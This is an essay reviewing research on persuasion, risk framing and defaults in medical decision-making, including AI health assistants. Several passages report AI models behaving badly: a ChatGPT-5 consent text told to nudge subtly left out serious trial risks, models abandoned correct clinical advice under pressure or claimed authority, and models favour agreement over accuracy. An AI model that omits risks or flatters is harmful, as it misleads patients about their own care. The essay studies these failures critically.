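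They also worry that the system may be too persuasive. They cite one experiment in which GPT-4 changed people's minds in debate more often than human opponents did, especially when it had personal information about them, and another in which it lastingly weakened belief in conspiracy theories. They admit that nobody knows whether a model told to "actively persuade" a patient would keep to sound reasons or start selecting facts to suit its case. They propose warning users, advising them to discuss the conversation with a clinician, and perhaps using a second model to check whether the first has slipped into manipulation. The second model could catch a one-sided statistic, because the missing half is public knowledge. It would be less able to judge whether the emphasis suited this particular patient, since it would have only the same transcript.

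### Keeping the AI to information

Jemima Allen and Dominic Wilkinson, who wrote that paper with two others, are more cautious when the patients are children. In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) imagine Emily, an 11-year-old gymnast with a curved spine. Her surgeons recommend fusing part of it. Her father agrees, her mother would rather continue with the brace, and Emily is afraid of losing her flexibility. The hospital gives the family an AI system that they can question from home. It tells Emily whether she will be able to carry her school bag, gives her father the success rates, and helps them all list questions for the surgeon, while the clinical team reads the transcripts. After several weeks the family chooses surgery. Because everyone ends up accepting the recommendation, the case doesn't cover the situation that worries Allen and colleagues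 most, in which a young person says no.

For that situation they draw a line at the moment of decision. Before it, clinicians may explain, answer worries and argue. After a competent young person has made an informed refusal, they think that prompting her to reconsider may cross into coercion, especially if a machine does it again and again. Children are also easier to influence, because the younger ones tend to treat digital agents as people and may not see that something is trying to persuade them. Allen and colleagues propose five principles for the design of such systems:

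- Give clear and accurate information about treatments and their consequences, and make sure that people understand it, without applying pressure.
- Watch for distress, anxiety or uncertainty, and refer the person promptly to a clinician.
- Record the reasons for a refusal, everyone's concerns, and patterns such as hesitation or repeated questions about the same risk.
- Respond according to the person's legal standing, which differs for a competent young person, a parent, and a child who cannot yet consent but is reluctant.
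- Keep the child, the family and the clinical team in touch with one another, while respecting confidentiality.

When a young person refuses a treatment that could help, clinicians take over and decide what to do, including whether to involve a court. They also remain responsible for consent, and one of them must review the AI's conversations.

Allen and colleagues give three reasons for using AI despite the risks. First, families already struggle with short appointments, poor communication and doctors who know far more than they do. Second, the risks are design problems that careful developers may be able to reduce. Third, leaving things as they are also does moral harm, because a family that does not understand a decision cannot make it freely. The second reason is a hope about future systems. The first and third are persuasive, but they support an AI that explains decisions, not one that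 tries to overcome a refusal.

Drawing the line at the moment of decision also relies on a doubtful account of clinical practice. Allen and colleagues write that clinicians do not typically encourage a competent adult to reconsider an informed decision. But persuasion in Kaldjian's sense begins when a patient turns down a recommendation, and the British Medical Association's guidance also leaves room for a change of mind. Stopping at the first informed refusal would therefore be a stricter rule for AI than many clinicians follow. That may be sensible, since an AI system does not run out of time as a doctor does, but the rule needs to be justified by that difference rather than by clinical practice.

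The record-keeping is also awkward, because a system that never presses Emily but reports each hesitation to the people who recommended the operation gives them material they can use to persuade her. Allen and colleagues would have the system tell families at the outset that the paediatrician can read the conversations. This is fair to families, although some children will then say less.

### Persuasion as part of a human relationship

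Other writers think no design would be enough, because the relationship between the persuader and the patient is what makes persuasion acceptable. Kaldjian (2024), in *Persuasion in healthcare needs virtue, narrative and a relational concept of autonomy*, ties persuasion to the moral relationship between patient and clinician but doesn't discuss AI. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, makes the best recent case against handing such work to machines, though the paper is about care in general.

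Care, as Wagner defines it, involves responding to a patient's needs as they arise, attending to her as a particular person, and being answerable for how one interpreted those needs and what one did about them. Trust in a clinician includes both confidence that the advice is accurate and an expectation that the clinician will answer for it. Wagner gives the example of a patient who has gone home from hospital and gets automated messages asking about pain, fever and medicines. The system may catch a danger sign and reply in a reassuring tone, but nobody is there to interpret an ambiguous answer, notice what the patient has left out, or take responsibility for a mistake.

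The argument applies readily to persuasion. Someone trying to change a reluctant patient's mind has to guess why she is reluctant, decide how hard to press and notice when to stop. The persuader may get any of these wrong, and on Wagner's view the patient is entitled to a person who made the judgement and can account for it.

Many therapists feel the same about their own work. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, a survey of mental health professionals in several countries, the most prominent theme in the written answers was that AI cannot replace the relationship between therapist and client. The respondents have an interest in saying so, but there is also a theory behind the view. According to *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, clients often re-create in therapy the fears and habits that trouble their other relationships, and the therapist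 helps by responding differently than they expect. The article concedes that some supportive conversations may not need a strong bond. Talking to someone about a blood thinner is probably closer to these than to treating trauma.

Some evidence points the other way. *The algorithmic patient* cites a growing number of studies in which automated systems produced clinically meaningful improvements in depression, anxiety and health behaviour, and reports that some people disclose more to a machine because it cannot judge them. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, explain how such results might affect the ethics. If trust, confidentiality and shared decision-making are valuable because they help to heal people, then an arrangement of patients, clinicians and AI systems that heals them equally well may be acceptable,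 even if it looks nothing like a traditional consultation. They add that even patient autonomy may be open to reinterpretation.

That last step concedes too much. If Hausman and Welch are right about autonomy, better results cannot make up for its loss. Ranisch and Salloch themselves worry that patients may have to accept effective systems even though "no one" is clearly accountable for their failures.

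Wagner's case is weaker if it depends on mutual feeling. A locum doctor who feels nothing for the woman and will never see her again may still give her good reasons to take the drug. The case is stronger if it depends on answerability, but people outside the conversation can provide that. Wagner accepts AI that assists clinicians as long as the clinicians remain answerable for interpreting and communicating with the patient, and objects mainly to AI that replaces them. In practice, this position is close to that of Allen and colleagues. They disagree about what good design can achieve, because Wagner fears that sharing the work between AI and clinicians will blur who is responsible, and that hospitals will gradually accept correct procedure as a substitute for care.

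### The blood thinner with a doctor and with an AI

Suppose the woman who refused the blood thinner has had the same family doctor for years. The doctor knows about the brother and knows that her patient wants above all to stay in her own home. The doctor gives her reasons, hears the refusal, and asks whether they can talk about it again next month. If the patient has a stroke in the meantime, the doctor will hear about it and may blame herself. Nancy Schoenborn, the physician who interviewed older women about persuasion, told Kusterbeck that after bad outcomes she has wondered whether she should have tried harder to persuade the patient.

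On the way home the woman types the story into a general chatbot and asks whether she was right. Her illness, her brother and her odds are what they were an hour ago, but much else has changed:

| | Family doctor | AI health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Has a professional duty to put the patient first | Belongs to a company that may profit from her subscription, her data or her continued use |
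| Knowledge of the case | Has examined her, holds her records and knows her history | Has what she types, plus any records she chooses to connect |
| How the conversation began | She came for treatment and expects a recommendation | She asked a question, perhaps hoping to hear that she was right |
| Answering for harm | She can complain to a regulator or sue | She may not be able to tell who is responsible |
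| Time and reach | One short appointment, one patient at a time | Any hour, for as long as she likes, with a great many people at once |
| What happens next | Can change the drug, watch for bleeding and raise the matter again | Can explain, and usually has to send her back to a clinician |

The gap in knowledge is narrowing. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes products such as ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI began to release in January 2026, and a class of assistants that can combine a user's account with data from her watch and her medical records. But these systems mostly work without supervision by a hospital or clinic, and Xie and colleagues warn that a patient can misread even accurate information when nobody supplies the clinical context. They also expect accountability to become diffuse when such advice does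 harm.

The referral that Allen and colleagues rely on also works differently in the two cases. In Emily's hospital, it puts a family in touch with a team that has read the conversation, whereas for the woman on her way home, it is a suggestion that she talk to the doctor she has just left.

The woman may also be able to change the assistant's advice more easily than her doctor's. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that AI models changed their clinical judgement more readily when an opinion came with higher professional authority or when they were pressed repeatedly. A plausible but invented clinician's opinion could move a model from the right answer to the wrong one. The opinions were attributed to clinicians, not patients, but patients often quote clinicians. If she writes that her cousin, a heart specialist, thinks aspirin would work just as well,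 the assistant may drop a correct recommendation that her own doctor would have defended. Ranisch and Salloch describe a related tendency of language models to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

The assistant may still put her brother's bleed in perspective, set out her own risks with and without the drug, and explain why her doctor's advice is sound, all of which she can check with a pharmacist. According to the table, it has much less standing to show her only the frightening figures or tell her that she ought to mind a bleed less than she does, because it has not earned the trust that either would require. It also has the time her doctor lacked, so it can ask exactly what happened to her brother and help her write down, for her next appointment, what she would need to know before changing her mind.

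## Does the way a risk is presented help or mislead the patient?

To put the woman's odds in perspective, a doctor or an AI health assistant has to choose how to state them, and there are always several accurate ways. Take an invented drug that prevents heart attacks. Among people like the patient, 10% have a heart attack within ten years if they take nothing, and 7.5% do if they take one tablet a day. Her doctor could describe the benefit in any of these ways:

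| Format | What the patient hears | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | The drug cuts your risk by 25% | 2.5 ÷ 10 |
| Absolute risk reduction | The drug cuts your risk by 2.5 percentage points | 10 − 7.5 |
| Number needed to treat | Forty people must take it for ten years to prevent one heart attack | 100 ÷ 2.5 |
| Chance of staying well | Your chance of avoiding a heart attack goes from 90% to 92.5% | 100 − 10 and 100 − 7.5 |
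| Tablets needed to take | It takes about 146,000 tablets to prevent one heart attack | 40 × 3,650 |

All five statements are true. Of 40 people who take the drug for ten years, 36 would not have had a heart attack even without it, three have one despite it, and one avoids a heart attack because of it. The relative figure is the only one in the table that doesn't show how much a patient stands to gain. A drug that cut a risk from 0.4% to 0.3% would also reduce it by 25%, but 1,000 people would have to take it for one of them to benefit.

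### Describing an operation by its survivors or its deaths

In the best-known experiment on medical framing, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 outpatients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some of them read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage:

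| Alive out of 100 | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read the same facts stated as deaths. Of 100 surgical patients, 10 would die during treatment, 32 would have died by one year and 66 by five years. Among people who read about survivors, 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read about deaths. McNeil and colleagues thought that the difference between no deaths and 10 felt larger than the difference between 100 survivors and 90. The framing influenced doctors too, so a doctor deciding how to present a risk to a patient may already have been swayed by how it was presented to them.

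Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, offer a simpler explanation, that some readers misunderstood the death figures. In their repeat of the experiment with 150 students in Milan, the gap was far wider: 81% chose surgery after reading about survivors and 20% after reading about deaths. Students of medicine and statistics did no better than the rest. Several of those who read about deaths complained that the sums were wrong. They had added 10, 32 and 66 to get 108 deaths among 100 patients, not realising that the 66 included the earlier deaths. The same mistake gave 101 deaths for radiation, which made it look like the safer treatment in the long run.

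Macchi and Zulato then reworded the death figures so that people could add them up: 10 die during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. In a second group of 180 students, 71% of those who read this version chose surgery, compared with 73% of those who read a matching version about survivors, so the framing effect disappeared. In a third study, 430 people read only about deaths, and 17% chose surgery with the original wording, compared with 69% with the new wording.

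Macchi and Zulato accept that other interpretations are possible, and an earlier, smaller study found a framing effect even when deaths were counted separately for each period. But if Macchi and Zulato are right, much of the framing effect came from people misunderstanding the figures. In that case, a surgeon who encounters it should explain the figures more clearly and doesn't need to choose a more encouraging set.

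Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, concludes that describing seemingly equivalent options differently often reverses people's preferences. He sees this more as a sign that human judgement is adaptive than as plain irrationality. It could be adaptive if listeners take a speaker's choice of words as a hint. A patient who hears "90 out of 100 survive" may reasonably infer that the surgeon recommends the operation. A surgeon who does recommend it could tell the patient directly.

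Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 101 studies of how to present differences between health risks. They found strong evidence, meaning credible and consistent findings rather than large effects, that people are keener on a treatment described as cutting the chance of death from 10% to 5% than on one described as raising survival from 90% to 95%. Mentioning death seems to push people towards a treatment that prevents it and, as in the lung cancer experiment, away from one that may cause it. A doctor who wants to steer a patient by framing therefore has to know which of these effects to expect.

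The review also found strong evidence that people are more willing to accept a treatment if the numbers come with a story about someone it helped, or if they are told that most people like them choose it. Most of the studies measured what people intended to do, and few tracked what they did.

### Relative figures and the patient's own values

The evidence on relative risk is the most consistent. In 14 of the 17 findings that Benda and colleagues compared, people were more willing to act when given a relative figure than when given absolute ones. The other three showed no significant difference.

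Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, ran one of the larger of these experiments and also asked whether people's choices matched their values. They asked 2,978 adults recruited online, mostly from North America and Norway, to imagine having high cholesterol. Taking statins would mean a tablet every day and $50 a month. Before hearing how well the drugs work, everyone rated how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay the money and to take the tablets. Carling and colleagues subtracted the ratings for cost and tablets from the rating for heart disease, so a high score meant someone cared a lot about avoiding heart disease and little about the burden of treatment.

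Each person then saw one of six descriptions of the same benefit, a cut of 30% in a ten-year risk of 6%. That works out at 1.8 percentage points, or about one person helped for every 56 who take the drug. Of those who saw the relative figure, 74% chose statins. In the five groups that saw an absolute format, between 51% and 56% did. The gap hardly changed with people's values:

| Score for wanting protection | Predicted to choose statins, relative figure | Predicted to choose statins, absolute formats |
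|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 66% | 46% |
| Median | 76% | 55% |
| Upper quartile | 84% | 63% |

Someone who cared fairly little about protection but saw the relative figure was as likely to choose the drug as someone who cared a great deal but saw an absolute figure. The format, which the patient did not choose, affected the decision about as much as the difference in how much the two people cared about protection.

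The trial does not show that the extra people who chose statins were wrong to do so. In every group, those who valued protection more were more likely to take the drug, so people who saw the relative figure still acted on their values, but the figure made all of them more likely to take it. They could not have noticed this effect, since they were about as confident in their decisions as everyone else. When Carling and colleagues later showed everyone all six formats, 30% preferred the relative figure and 31% preferred *natural frequencies*, which are plain counts of people. Those who had made their decision with natural frequencies were also the most likely to say that they understood the information, and Carling and colleagues recommend this format.

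The participants were volunteers facing an imaginary decision, and 63% had at least 17 years of education. Carling and colleagues expected the results to hold for print and websites but perhaps not for conversation, where a doctor can adapt what she says. An AI health assistant is somewhere in between, because its user reads figures on a screen but can also ask what they mean.

### Mammograms in relative terms and scans in absolute terms

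*Beneficent Persuasion* recommends using the difference between relative and absolute figures to persuade patients. When a mammogram is the right choice for a patient, the doctor should state the reduction in deaths from breast cancer in relative terms. When a healthy patient with no risk factors wants a full-body CT scan "just to be sure", the doctor should state the benefit in absolute terms or emphasize the risks, such as false alarms.

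*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* reports that mammogram screening that reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25% saves one woman in every 1,000. Together, these figures imply that about four in 1,000 would die of the disease without screening and three with it. Suppose the unneeded scan also prevented one death in 1,000. A doctor following the advice would describe the same benefit as "a quarter" to the mammogram patient and "one in a thousand" to the patient asking about the scan.

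Swindell and colleagues' reason is that both patients are prone to bias. The woman who skips her mammogram may think she is due for a break after a year of other illnesses. The doctor may use one bias to offset another. They add that marketers have long used the same methods to sell unhealthy products. A defender could also point out that "one in a thousand" is not neutral either, because it makes a benefit that saves many lives across a country sound negligible.

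But the patient agrees to the mammogram without knowing how much it is likely to help her. She may know that it can be painful and can raise a false alarm, but she can't weigh those drawbacks against the benefit when her doctor has left out its size. The size of the benefit is also the fact that women with different priorities are most likely to judge differently. If doctors later advise her to stop screening because of her age, the same method would have them switch from "a quarter" to "one in a thousand", and she might wonder why nobody had mentioned the second figure before.

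The omission is also unnecessary, since the doctor could say "three women in 1,000 die of it instead of four, which is a quarter fewer". The 2010 advice is better for the CT patient, because she hears the figure she needs. *Beneficent Persuasion* cites Carling's trial in support of framing, although Carling and colleagues ran it to find the format that best lets people decide by their own values.

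Current guidance agrees with Carling. PIF, the UK's Patient Information Forum, advises writers of health information to use absolute risk and warns that relative risk on its own can mislead. It also advises them to keep the same denominator, so that readers compare 1 in 100 with 2 in 100 rather than with 1 in 50. Writers should also consider giving both sides, such as the 3 in 100 who had a side effect and the 97 who did not. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for writers of patient decision aids, adds that a figure should state the group and time period it applies to. For example, "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" doesn't tell readers whose chance it is or over how long.

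*Creating a Conversation* describes a decision aid for statins. Its designers rejected relative figures because these might mislead patients in favour of the drug. Instead, they drew rows of happy and unhappy faces so that a patient could see at once how many people had heart attacks and how many did not.

Even the recommended formats affect how large a risk seems. According to *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people judged a risk to be lowest when they saw a percentage, higher when they saw "x out of 100", and highest when they saw "1 in x". In an experiment in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people expected a greater risk of fever from a flu vaccine, and of palpitations from an antidepressant, when they read how many patients get the side effect rather than how many do not. They also expected a greater risk when they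 read frequencies rather than percentages. Doctors have a legitimate reason to word risks gently, because people who expect a side effect are more likely to feel one (the *nocebo* effect).

A doctor therefore can't present a risk in a way that has no effect on the patient, but she can choose a format the patient will understand and use it for both benefits and harms. This matters most when a treatment has both, as the blood thinner does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that of 100 women like the one who refused it, 10 would have a stroke over some years without the drug and four with it, while two would have a serious bleed without it and five with it. Someone who wanted her to take the drug could tell her that it cuts her risk of stroke by 60% and causes three extra bleeds per 100 women, while someone who didn't could tell her that it prevents six strokes per 100 women and multiplies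 her risk of a serious bleed by two and a half. Both statements are true, but she can't compare the benefit with the harm until she has both in the same form.

### The surgeon who quotes only survival rates

Blumenthal-Barby's questions about autonomy and the relationship help to judge a surgeon who tells a lung cancer patient that 90 out of 100 people survive the operation but doesn't mention that 10 die. He blocks none of her options, as long as he also tells her about radiation. But she does not know that he chose the figure for its effect, and it is hard to tell how she would feel if she did. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a small study in which 25 of 26 participants preferred survival information in positive terms. This is good evidence that people like positive wording, but weaker evidence that they would accept a surgeon leaving out the deaths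 to get them to sign the consent form.

Blumenthal-Barby holds doctors to a stricter standard than families. She expects her mother, but not her physician, to exaggerate the harms of smoking. A patient may find it reasonable for a doctor to try to influence her and still not endorse the decision she reached as a result. If the patient finds out, Blumenthal-Barby thinks, whether the relationship suffers depends on whether she attributes the doctor's behavior to "care and courage" or "arrogance and laziness."

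The lung cancer figures provide another reason, which her questions do not bring out. Patients are more likely to be alive after five years if they have surgery, but more likely to be alive after one year if they have radiation. A patient who wants above all to see a grandchild born next spring might sensibly choose radiation, while one with young children might choose surgery. Even under the 2010 rule, a surgeon may not push for either treatment in a case like this before asking what the patient wants.

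Blumenthal-Barby would have the surgeon begin with survival and then say how many people die. The COVID-19 guidelines recommend giving deaths first and then translating them once into survivors, because participants preferred the positive version but may have understood its numbers less well. Giving both figures may not cancel the influence of the positive one. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality figures were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only mortality figures. The survival figures may have outweighed the mortality figures, or the mortality figures alone may have been misleading, as the Milan students' calculations suggest. Either way, a patient given both has the same figures as the surgeon.

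### Consent texts from a language model

When a language model explains a risk, whoever writes its instructions can choose the frame for every patient at once. Rudra, Balke and colleagues (2026) tested how such instructions affect research consent texts, in a paper summarised in TU Braunschweig's *New paper* (2026). They had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts for a first-in-human cancer trial, which gives people a drug that nobody has taken before. The first text used a standard instruction, the second an instruction to be strictly neutral, and the third an instruction to nudge people subtly towards taking part. They then compared the texts on voluntariness, risks and discomforts, possible benefits, and scientific and social value.

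The nudging text emphasised the close monitoring, the reversibility of effects and the contribution to science. It left out serious risks that the other two disclosed, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a potentially dangerous change in the heart's electrical rhythm. Leaving out bleeding is more than a shift in wording, although TU Braunschweig presents the text as a case of small shifts in wording that change no facts. Leaving out such a risk fits what Blumenthal-Barby calls omission, and a doctor who did it to fill places in a trial would be doing what the judges condemned in *Montgomery*. Miller and Rollnick ruled out even motivational interviewing, a much gentler method, as a way to get consent for research.

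This was a case study of one trial and one model, and no patients read the texts, so it can't show how many people would have enrolled. It is mildly reassuring that the model disclosed the risks when nobody had told it to persuade, but worrying that a request for a *subtle* nudge was enough to make it leave out serious ones. A hospital manager who asked for a "more encouraging" leaflet might get the same result without intending it, and a patient who saw only the finished text would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

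Rudra and colleagues propose five safeguards:

- Make neutrality the default way for such systems to communicate.
- Regulate the instructions given to the model, and forbid framing that aims at recruitment.
- Have independent people scrutinise how developers tune the model.
- Keep the process open to audit, with ethics committees documenting instructions, outputs and safeguards.
- Set out explicitly which kinds of influence the system may use.

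Every format influences people somewhat, so neutrality has to be defined before anyone can enforce it. The guidance for human writers provides most of a definition: absolute figures, the same denominator throughout, a stated group and period, and the same treatment for benefits and harms. An auditor could check a model's text against this list and compare its risks with those in the trial protocol. These checks would catch an omitted bleeding risk or a relative figure without a baseline. They would be much less useful for a warm paragraph about contributing to science, which contains no figures.

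A patient can more easily correct a misleading account of risk from an assistant that answers questions than one from a leaflet. A woman with atrial fibrillation who is considering an anticoagulant can ask how many of 100 women like her would have a stroke and how many a serious bleed, with the drug and without it. She needs all four numbers, and if the assistant doesn't know enough about her to estimate them, she can ask her doctor.

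## Do default options serve what patients want?

Even when a patient can compare all the figures, the care she receives can depend on which box somebody ticked in advance. Medicine has many such defaults, which take effect unless somebody acts, and many of them were never deliberately chosen. For example, if a seriously ill patient can no longer speak and has left no instructions, hospitals usually try to keep him alive unless somebody asks for something different.

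### Three ways a default can work

If a clinic books a mammogram for every woman of a certain age and writes to tell her the date, more women will probably attend than if it had only invited them to book. Psychologists usually offer three explanations. The first is inertia, since cancelling takes a phone call that a woman may never get round to making. The second is implied recommendation, since she may assume the clinic booked the scan because its doctors think she should have it. The third is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. Once she has an appointment, cancelling it feels like giving something up.

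How well her attendance reflects what she wants depends on why the default worked. If she took the booking as advice, she acted on a reason, though an unspoken one, and the clinic misled her only if its doctors do not recommend the scan. If she went out of inertia, her attendance is weak evidence of what she wants. But inertia also keeps women who want a mammogram from booking one, so a default may still match what most women want. Loss aversion is harder to judge because it changes how much she values the appointment, and it is not obvious whether her view before or after the booking better reflects what she wants.

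The remedy also depends on why the default works. If a patient mistakes an automatic booking for advice, telling her that the clinic books everyone corrects that impression. Letting her cancel with a one-word reply reduces inertia. Neither does much about loss aversion. Most trials measure only the total effect of a default, so any clues to the cause have to come from the set-up.

### One sentence in the offer of an HIV test

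Over two years, research staff in the emergency department of San Francisco General Hospital told 4,800 patients that they were offering everyone a rapid HIV test. They ended with one of three sentences, chosen at random. aidsmap's *Opt-out approach can boost HIV testing rates* gives the results, which Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues published in 2016:

| How staff ended the offer | Patients who took the test |
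|---|---|
| Opt-in: patients could tell staff if they wanted a test | 38.0% |
| Active choice: "Would you like a test today?" | 51.3% |
| Opt-out: "You will be tested unless you decline" | 65.9% |

The active-choice question has no default, yet 13 percentage points more patients took the test after it than after the opt-in offer. Some patients in the opt-in group would presumably have said yes if asked directly, so the opt-in default served them badly. The opt-out sentence added another 15 points, which are harder to interpret because those patients would not have said yes to a plain question. Declining took only a word, so effort can't explain much of the difference. These patients may have taken the sentence as medical advice, or been reluctant to refuse somebody standing by the bed. Acceptance also varied a good deal between the staff members making the offer, although all of them were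 supposed to follow a script.

*Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing* (Montoy, Dow and Kaplan, 2018) reported on the whole trial of 8,715 patients, in which staff also offered some patients money. One dollar made no significant difference to acceptance of testing, five dollars raised it by 10.5 percentage points and ten dollars by 15. Changing one sentence to make the offer opt-out instead of opt-in raised it by 23.9 points. Among patients at high risk of HIV, acceptance rose from 48% with the opt-in offer and no money to 80% with the opt-out offer and ten dollars.

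The main outcome was whether patients accepted an HIV test. People who have HIV gain a great deal from finding out early, but a count of accepted tests does not show how many patients benefited in this way, or how many later wished they had declined. Staff explained the experiment only after recording each patient's answer. They then asked for consent to take part in the study, which is different from asking whether the patient would still have chosen the test.

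White, Scribner and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction*, surveyed patients at a hospital in Oakland that had moved from opt-in to opt-out testing. Satisfaction was 95% before the change and 94% after. They surveyed only patients who had completed the screening, so the results exclude people who felt pressured and refused.

### Boxes already marked on an advance directive

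An advance directive is a document in which people set out the care they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, recruited 132 patients with incurable diseases of the chest, mostly lung cancer and chronic lung disease, and gave each a real, legally valid form. One version already had an X beside care that aims at comfort, and another had an X beside care that aims at extending life. The third had no marks. Patients could cross out a marked option and initial a different one. Scott Halpern, who was also one of the three authors of *Beneficent Persuasion*, then led a larger trial with 515 seriously ill patients, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020). These are the shares who chose comfort, among patients who returned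 a completed form:

| Version of the form | 2013 trial (94 patients) | 2020 trial (264 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort already marked | 77% | 63.5% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 49.5% |
| Extending life already marked | 43% | 37.5% |

The defaults also affected patients' choices about particular treatments. In the 2013 trial, 54% of patients with the comfort form turned down a feeding tube, compared with 26% of those with the life-extending form.

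The forms differed in the order of the options as well as in the X. In 2013, Halpern and colleagues put the marked option first, and they put comfort first on the unmarked form. The difference between 77% and 61% therefore reflects only the mark, while the difference between 61% and 43% reflects both the mark and the order. Many patients never returned a form, including nearly half of those in the larger trial. If these patients count as not having chosen comfort, the figures for the 2020 trial fall to 33.9%, 28.5% and 22.0%, though the difference remains statistically significant.

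Both teams told patients about the defaults afterwards. In the 2013 trial, an investigator telephoned each patient who had returned a form, explained the form's three versions, read back the patient's choices and asked whether the patient wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider. One changed only the person who would decide on his behalf, and the other never returned a new form. Halpern and colleagues take this as evidence that defaults influence patients even after they learn about them.

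The call is weaker evidence that patients endorsed their choices, because the choice already on the form had become the new default. A patient who said "leave it as it is" had nothing more to do, whereas a new directive needs the signatures of two witnesses or a notary. A better test would have given patients a blank form and asked them to choose again.

The defaults also did not bring the benefits that might have justified them. In the 2020 trial, patients with the comfort form spent no fewer days alive and out of hospital than patients with the unmarked form. The researchers found no differences in quality of life, conflict over decisions, place of death, admissions to intensive care or hospital costs. Halpern had expected some of these to improve, according to *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020). The outcomes may have been similar partly because a directive has little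 effect until a patient loses the ability to decide. The marked boxes clearly changed patients' written choices, but the trial found no evidence that they made patients' lives better or worse.

The default that matches most people's wishes also varies between groups of patients. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* describes a similar experiment with Chinese patients who had advanced cancer. On one of the forms with no option preselected, 16.3% chose comfort and 58.1% chose to extend life. Preselecting comfort doubled its share to 32.6%. A hospital there that copied the comfort default from Philadelphia would steer patients away from the option most of them choose unprompted.

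### Referrals that go ahead unless a clinician cancels them

Some defaults affect the clinician's decision first. Palliative care specialists treat symptoms and help seriously ill patients plan, but many patients never see one because nobody refers them. In *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024), 11 American hospitals switched, one after another in random order, to a system that automatically ordered a consultation for older patients with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Doctors could cancel the order, but did so for fewer than 10% of patients, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study shows that default palliative care consultations for patients increases support*.

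Among 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, 43.9% had a consultation under the new system, compared with 16.6% before. Consultations also happened about a day earlier. The main outcome, length of hospital stay, did not change overall. Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care* reports a planned secondary analysis in which the stay was 9.6% shorter for patients who had a consultation only because of the default. More patients left with an order not to resuscitate, and more went on to hospice care. Deaths in hospital did not differ significantly, which is reassuring. But an order not to resuscitate is a good result only for a patient who wants one, and the number of orders doesn't show how many patients did.

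*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did ask patients. It included 562 people with advanced cancer at 15 clinics in Tennessee. Every Sunday, an algorithm used medical records and national guidelines to score patients' need for palliative care. At seven of the clinics, the clinician then received a message announcing a referral and could stop it within 48 hours by giving a reason. If the clinician did nothing, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered a visit.

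Clinicians let the referral stand for 265 of 296 patients, and 166 of them agreed to a visit. At the clinics with the default, 43.9% of patients saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% at the other clinics. Among patients who died, 6.5% at the clinics with the default had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% at the others. Yet patients at the clinics with the default reported no better quality of life and felt no more heard and understood. About half of the patients who answered the first questionnaire did not complete one at 24 weeks, so the trial could have missed a benefit.

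Parikh and colleagues' design is easier to defend than a pre-checked box on a form, because the default never decided anything for the patient. The default relied on the inertia of busy clinicians. Patients still answered a direct question, and more than a third said no.

Defaults appear to have much less effect when the patient still has to act. Mehta, Teel and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients*, invited people with high blood pressure to join a home monitoring programme. They sent some of them the monitor in advance, with a letter that presented taking part as the default, partly hoping that people would value something they already had. Of this group 37.5% enrolled, compared with 33.9% of those sent only an invitation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups still had to answer the phone and agree. This one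 modest trial suggests that loss aversion has little effect on its own once inertia no longer favours enrolment.

### Vaccine conversations that begin by assuming consent

A doctor can also set a default by how she opens a conversation. In a *presumptive* opening, she says something like "Sara is due for 2 shots today". In a *participatory* one, she asks how the parent feels about vaccines. Douglas Opel, a paediatrician in Seattle, and colleagues began by filming real appointments. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Mean business when discussing vaccines*, parents were about 17 times more likely to resist after a participatory opening than after a presumptive one.

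That figure probably exaggerates the effect of the wording, because the openings were not randomly assigned and doctors who expect a parent to object may ask more gently. In *The Influence of Provider Communication Behaviors on Parental Vaccine Acceptance*, which analysed 111 filmed discussions, parents accepted more vaccines after a presumptive opening but rated the visit more highly after a participatory one. Hofstetter, Robinson and colleagues (2017) found no such difference in parents' experience of discussions about flu vaccine.

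Randomised trials have found more modest effects. Noel Brewer and colleagues trained some clinics to announce that a child was due for the HPV vaccine, which prevents several cancers, and others to have an open conversation about it. According to Pharmacy Times' *Conversation a powerful motivator to get more people vaccinated*, coverage rose by about 5% more at clinics trained to make announcements than at control clinics, while the conversation training made no difference.

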